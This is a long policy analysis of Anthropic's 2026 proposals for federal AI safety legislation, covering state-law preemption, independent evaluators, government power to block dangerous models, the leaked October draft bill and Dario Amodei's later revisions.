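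Anthropic was least definite about blocking power. It described a federal agency that could act if a company had not completed the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might then impose fines, bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

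Anthropic also listed ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, perhaps with temporary orders available when a catastrophe was imminent. They could also forbid it to act on its own judgment of the risk, which would leave it unable to intervene if government scientists thought a model was dangerous but the developer and a properly qualified evaluator disagreed.

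Two days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The government acted without a law designed for the purpose and without due process for the company, which strengthened the case for some statutory power to block models. A power with defined grounds and quick judicial review would also protect Anthropic, so supporting one is less of a sacrifice than it first appears.

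### Which federal law would satisfy the clause

Read strictly, the word "strongest" in the clause would require the toughest option on every point, including an agency that could stop a release without going to court first. But Anthropic also wrote that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as AI advances. It wanted a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and fines alone might count as deterrence. The announcement that accompanied Amodei's essay called for a federal law "at least as strong as the framework," which itself permits a lighter start.

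A national version of SB 53 would not meet Anthropic's June 2026 conditions on either reading, though it would have been enough six months earlier. It would not require independent evaluation or grant any power over dangerous models, and its computing threshold would be too high.

Suppose instead that Congress required evaluations every six months and let an agency ask a court to block a model that an evaluator had found dangerous. This would probably satisfy Anthropic, which listed court enforcement among its own options, although on a strict reading it might fall short because the agency could not act alone. The public would be much less safe if Congress left out temporary orders, because a model could stay on the market during the lawsuit.

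If Congress passed that law in 2027 with a preemption clause, and in 2029 Massachusetts required evaluators to approve models before release, the state law would be preempted. Congress would have expressly occupied the testing of models for catastrophic risk, so the rule about ambiguity would not save the state law. Anthropic's clause allows Congress to bar stricter state laws in this way but does not require it to. If Congress did so, Anthropic would have no ground in its published terms to object.

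The company's later conduct points to the lenient reading. When a draft bill it had circulated in Congress leaked in October, a spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July.

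### The missing expiry date

The framework has no provision to end preemption after a fixed period or return power to the states if the federal standard fell behind. Anthropic did expect its proposals to become outdated. It wanted an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and it wrote that the list of risks might need to change, that risk reports might need to be more frequent, and that agency rules could "potentially" keep the guidance current.

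All of these updates depend on the federal government, and an administration that disliked the law could decline to make them. The clause also applies only to what Congress enacts, so a strong statute would satisfy it even if the responsible agency had no staff or no interest in enforcing it. SB 53 has a better safeguard. It lets a federal rule on incident reports stand in for California's only while the federal rule is strong enough, and Anthropic could have applied that test to preemption as a whole.

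### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 4

Congress already had a proposal that Anthropic's terms could apply to. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it would write many of the states' rules for frontier developers into federal law and add regular audits by licensed outside organizations. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would oversee the system, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

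| | Advanced AI Framework | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| Outside evaluation | Begins within six months, then "regularly" | Begins within a year, then every six months |
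| Incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties | Rise with repeated violations and global revenue | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Models found dangerous | Options from fines to bans | No clear remedy |
| State laws displaced | Those on functions Congress expressly occupies | Those "specifically regulating" model development |
| End of preemption | None | After three years |

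The draft would fail Anthropic's test of strength mainly because a developer might not have to do anything if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. Bullock points out this gap, noting that the developer could face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records. The draft was stricter than the framework in a few places, including the 24-hour deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident also did not require anyone to have been harmed. The framework counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

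The draft's preemption was also much broader than Anthropic's clause would allow. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office confirming that the draft would override a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. Neither is a catastrophic-risk measure. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly also override Texas's ban on developing AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic discrimination law. Many chatbot laws that protect children might be overridden too, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's SB 315 would survive, but Trahan's office listed it among the laws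 the draft would "federalize."

Anthropic appears to have made no public statement on the draft. It came closest in its June 10 announcement, where it said that the government's authority to block models should go beyond "existing proposals in Congress." That implies that Anthropic considered the draft too weak to justify preemption, but it did not name the draft or openly oppose it, although it had six days to do so before publishing its own terms.

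Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets. The same objection applies to Anthropic's framework, which would give evaluators access to a company's most capable models. The framework would forbid evaluators to copy or disclose confidential information and would require them to have strong security. These rules would reduce the risk, but each additional organization with access would still be another target for thieves. Axios predicted that the framework would revive the charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, though the framework's thresholds would again exempt small companies.

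A more practical objection is that Anthropic may have set conditions that Congress will not accept. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, and the draft faced opposition even though its requirements were weaker than those Anthropic wanted. If no federal law can meet Anthropic's conditions, they amount to a defense of state regulation. Companies that want one national rule could fairly complain about that, but the position is reasonable if Anthropic believes a weak federal law would be worse than none.

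### Amodei's estimates of the danger

In June 2026, Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI would cause civilization to collapse, according to an account of an interview dated June 18 on the Chinese news site Huxiu (*Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026)). In September 2025, he had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)). Such figures are personal judgments, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives them is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)).

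Even the low end of Amodei's range is hard to reconcile with his comparison to aviation, since no regulator would let an aircraft fly if it thought the design had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on board. His estimate concerns the whole future of AI, not the release of any one model, so it does not show that the government should ban the models of 2026. But it makes the framework look modest, because evaluators could publish a warning only after a model was in use, and the government might have to win a lawsuit before acting on it.

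Amodei accepted that the framework might not be enough for long. He wrote that "perhaps relatively soon" the strongest AI systems might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes and threaten humanity, and that more aggressive regulation might then be necessary. He did not ask for it yet because he thought lawmakers would struggle to target it well, just as they would have struggled in 2024 to write the rules he was now proposing. Three months later, he said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

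His reason for waiting is sound as far as it goes, because laws aimed at dangers nobody understands can waste effort and miss the real problem. But it is also a reason to keep the law easy to strengthen, and under a ceiling only Congress could strengthen it. Amodei began his essay by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature who takes a full day to say hello, and wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be only a year or two away.

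### The case for a federal floor without a ceiling

Congress could avoid this problem by enacting the framework and leaving states free to do more. In a June 18 letter opposing the Great American AI Act, a coalition argued that Congress could pass the draft's worthwhile provisions "on their own merits, whenever it likes" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the floor states have set into a federal ceiling.

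Bullock offers the best argument for trading away some state power. Only the federal government, he writes, has the expertise and resources to supervise frontier developers properly. Under California's law, for instance, Elon Musk's xAI can comply with a cursory safety framework, whereas a federal agency could set a minimum standard of quality. He would accept a law that replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, though he thought the draft would do more harm than good. His point about expertise supports a strong federal law, but a law that set a federal minimum and let states go further would create the same agency with the same powers.

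The case for a ceiling is therefore mostly political. Obernolte, a leading Republican advocate of preemption, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to back preemption. He is unlikely to have agreed to new federal duties without preemption. A ceiling also has some practical benefit, because separate evaluations in many states would repeat much of the same work and give more outsiders access to dangerous models. Neither reason requires a permanent ceiling. Obernolte had already accepted a three-year limit in the June 4 draft, so Anthropic could have included an expiry date in its conditions without asking for more than he had offered.

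## The draft federal bill leaked in October 2026 and Anthropic's revised position

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft put the June framework into statutory language and would have displaced the main state laws on frontier AI. Supporters of strict AI laws attacked it as too weak, and Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company "found itself on the defensive." Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause. By early December, Amodei wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

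### The leak and the draft's terms

Politico cited three unnamed people who knew of the lobbying, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic confirmed the draft, and a spokesperson described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, later said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shown the text to a few of them. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, dates the draft's last edit to September 29.

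The draft used the framework's computing threshold, along with a $500 million revenue test. Covered companies would write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

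To stop the model, Commerce would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could halt it for 45 days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

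The draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure of risks, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Those three subjects make up most of SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, and the Massachusetts proposal is entirely about evaluation. States would have kept their common law on liability and their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers. Courts would have resolved ambiguities in the states' favor.

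Anthropic was therefore asking Congress to override the kind of law it was urging Massachusetts to pass. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger AI safety laws.

### Comparison with the June framework and the FRONTIER Act

Critics mainly compared the leaked draft with the FRONTIER Act, the July successor to Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the deployment of a dangerous model.

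| | Advanced AI Framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the company; government ratings and random assignment suggested | Must meet standards and hold a license | Register and certify themselves; companies may pay them |
| Blocking a model | Options from fines to bans, with or without a court | Government can stop deployment | Court order only, at Commerce's request |
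| State laws displaced | Those on functions Congress expressly occupies | Those governing frontier AI | Those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
| State power to suspend a model | Left to Congress | Not expressly barred | Barred on catastrophic-risk grounds |

The draft kept the June conditions on liability and ambiguity. Of the framework's options for blocking power, it used the one that best protected developers, which required a court order for every suspension. Anthropic had mentioned imminent catastrophe in June as a reason to let an agency get a temporary order quickly, but the draft made imminence a requirement for any order. It also dropped the framework's other grounds for halting a model, such as a skipped evaluation or an unqualified evaluator.

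Even so, the draft stayed within the framework, which had allowed for lighter rules at first. Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects because it had good provisions on companies' security and on handling containment failures and automated AI research.

### The dispute over state law and evaluators

Hashim's main complaint about preemption was that the draft could not adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and with state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He called this indefensible for Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create a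 federal regime that can evolve.

Cimino responded in a post on X, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like," and that Congress should override state law on AI safety only with a "very strong federal standard." He said this had been Anthropic's position since 2024. But in 2025 Amodei was willing to let a federal law that required only transparency supersede state laws, which is hard to reconcile with Cimino's claim.

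Cimino also pointed out that federal law already preempts state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Those examples help his critics, because the federal government licenses a reactor before it operates and approves a high-risk device before anyone can sell it. Under Anthropic's draft, states would have given up power to a department that had to win a lawsuit rather than to a regulator that could refuse permission.

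His political argument is better. He wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not constrain regulation at the state or federal level. A bill with no preemption might not advance in a Republican-controlled Congress. But this explains only why a bill would contain some preemption. The FRONTIER Act also preempted state frontier laws, and its sponsors had obtained licensed evaluators and a stronger blocking power in the same Congress.

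Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave the same warning about the draft's evaluators as he had about Illinois, that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft gave Commerce no way to reject an evaluator for poor work.

Cimino conceded part of this. He called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said a revision would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. In June, Anthropic had listed the licensing of evaluators among the functions Congress might take over, so the concession went further than restoring the framework's terms. The revision would fix the problem only in states that acted, and a company could still face no standard in the others. States could also require a company to be able to shut down a model,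 but they could not order it to do so.

### The dispute over blocking a model

Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm to the public from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove it to get an order, but the wording would still give a developer's lawyers an extra argument.

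Calvin also thought the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give the state that power, so states would mainly have lost the ability to create it later. This was consistent with Fernandez's view that only the federal government should block deployment, but it made the weakness of the federal government's power to do so matter more.

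Cimino defended the courts' role as a protection against abuse. He wanted judges to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used." Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, since that summer's export controls had shut down two of its models after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls."

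Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the comparison with workplace safety failed because officials can weigh harms against benefits when dangers are ordinary, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to reverse. He also noted that under the workplace safety law a court can order a halt before hearing from the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down and then quickly defend the decision in court. He thought it could already do this in practice, as it had with Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion."

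Cimino added that the draft did not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, it would have created a slow, demanding procedure for safety cases but left the improvised one in place, so it would not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of the summer's shutdown. Mowshowitz's proposal deals with both problems by giving the developer a prompt hearing without exposing the public to the risk while the court decides.

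Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the risk threshold directly from California law. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do come from SB 53, but California uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose. A high threshold is less harmful there than in a rule about when the government may intervene. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework also refer only to a "material" risk, and an "imminent" one is much harder to prove. Politico observed that none of the hacking incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The government could still have argued that a model that broke into computer systems might do far worse, but it would have had to persuade a judge that the catastrophe was imminent.

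Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that they had always been a compromise with industry, and that incidents such as the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face had since strengthened the case for lower ones. He also objected to the draft as a negotiating move, because lawmakers would treat a bill circulated by Anthropic as the company's request and bargain down from there.

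### "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

On November 30, six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five elements were risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and controls on the pace of the most capable models. He opposed a general pause but wrote that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely."

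Several of these proposals reverse choices in the draft. The technology analyst Michael Parekh writes in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) that government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and that the government could block a company's internal training run as well as a public release. An agency could hold back a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Parekh calls this close to a "license to train." Amodei still wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

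He also changed his position on state laws, writing that a federal law should be primarily a floor rather than a ceiling and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The June framework had let Congress forbid states from adding to the federal tests for catastrophic risk, but under the November position they generally could. The word "primarily" allows for exceptions. Cimino's October post suggests two likely ones, public disclosure of testing and incident reporting, because he thought common federal standards made sense for both.

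The entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg makes a broader case for a floor in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argues that states working in parallel produce independent ideas and cover ground that a single regulator would miss, and he quotes Amodei's 2025 op-ed in support. The drawback of this variety is the patchwork that supporters of preemption complain about.

The proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks had repeated his charge of "regulatory capture." He has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could place a heavier burden on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

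Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is stronger here than it was against the transparency rules of 2025. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a 14-day version of the waiting period, so it would adapt more easily than a new competitor approaching the frontier. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a limit on using AI to build AI would most burden the companies with the best models. The leaked draft looks more like capture in the usual sense, because it would have let companies pay evaluators who met no federal standard while shielding those companies from stricter state rules.

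### Amodei's statement of December 7

Amodei gave his account of the draft on X on December 7. He was replying to an advocate of AI safety laws whose article argued that Anthropic's lobbying did not match its public positions, and who doubted that the company would support strong rules in future. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation of the statement in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), without naming the critic. The October draft was good evidence for the critic's case, since Anthropic had publicly called for stronger state laws while privately offering Congress a text that would have displaced them.

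Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. His team had made the language look like a complete bill, and the text, which he had not read, preempted too much state law. He said he had told the team to go ahead after congressional offices asked for the framework in legal form, but had never seen the result as a serious attempt to pass a law. If he had, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to lawmakers in Washington.

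This explanation is believable, but it fits poorly with the company's October statement, in which its spokesperson presented the draft as policies Congress should act on. Lawmakers who received the draft could not have known that the chief executive had not read it. The mistake also concerned the displacement of state law, the one subject on which Anthropic had spent 16 months telling Congress to be careful.

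Amodei spent most of the statement defending Anthropic's wider record. He traced his approach to the failure of SB 1047 in California. He had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, so he spent weeks drafting alternatives and trying to reduce the industry's opposition. The companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic sent a letter of cautious support, and Amodei called the governor. He believes that safety advocates pushed too strong a bill and made the debate so partisan that they unintentionally strengthened the coalition that later campaigned for preemption.

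He described SB 53 similarly, saying that Anthropic had written a stronger draft but the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one other large company would be neutral. The law's passage then allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and to play what he considered a key part in the Illinois law. He also said that most of the company's work against federal preemption was private. That could explain its public silence on the 2025 defense bill, though outsiders cannot check his claim.

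The critic and Amodei disagree partly about what was politically possible. If a bill fails whenever every other large company opposes it, accepting a weaker one can be the best way to get any law. That reasoning justified supporting SB 53, which left other states free to go further, as Illinois soon did. It is much less convincing for a federal bill with a preemption clause, because a weak federal law would have stopped states from passing stronger ones.

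Amodei defended one part of the draft on its merits. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous procedure, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter and more careful. This is a good argument for requiring reasons and judicial review, but it does not show that the review must come before the agency acts. An agency that could briefly suspend a model and then had to defend the order in court would face the same discipline.

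### Federal legislation in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a law preempting state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act remains a House bill and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a separate AI safety bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who called the Senate bill the only viable option before 2027. By October, some safety groups were resisting it, as was Maria Cantwell, who wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

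The three senators came close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service. Anthropic evidently has enough influence to delay a federal bill, so the terms it would accept matter for the legislation as well as for the company's reputation.

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January. Many of them had rejected earlier preemption proposals because they feared weakening the laws in California, Illinois and New York. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, according to Parekh, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in September that House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power. The new majority can block a ceiling, but to enact a floor it will need President Trump's signature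 or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws.

Anthropic has not published a replacement for the preemption clause it promised in October to revise. Amodei wrote on December 7 that he was not sure the company would draft statutory language again. He thought an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on for their own bills might work better. Anthropic would then support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, according to how well they matched the principles in his November essay. Until it publishes a new clause or endorses a federal bill, lawmakers cannot tell exactly which state laws it would still let federal law displace.
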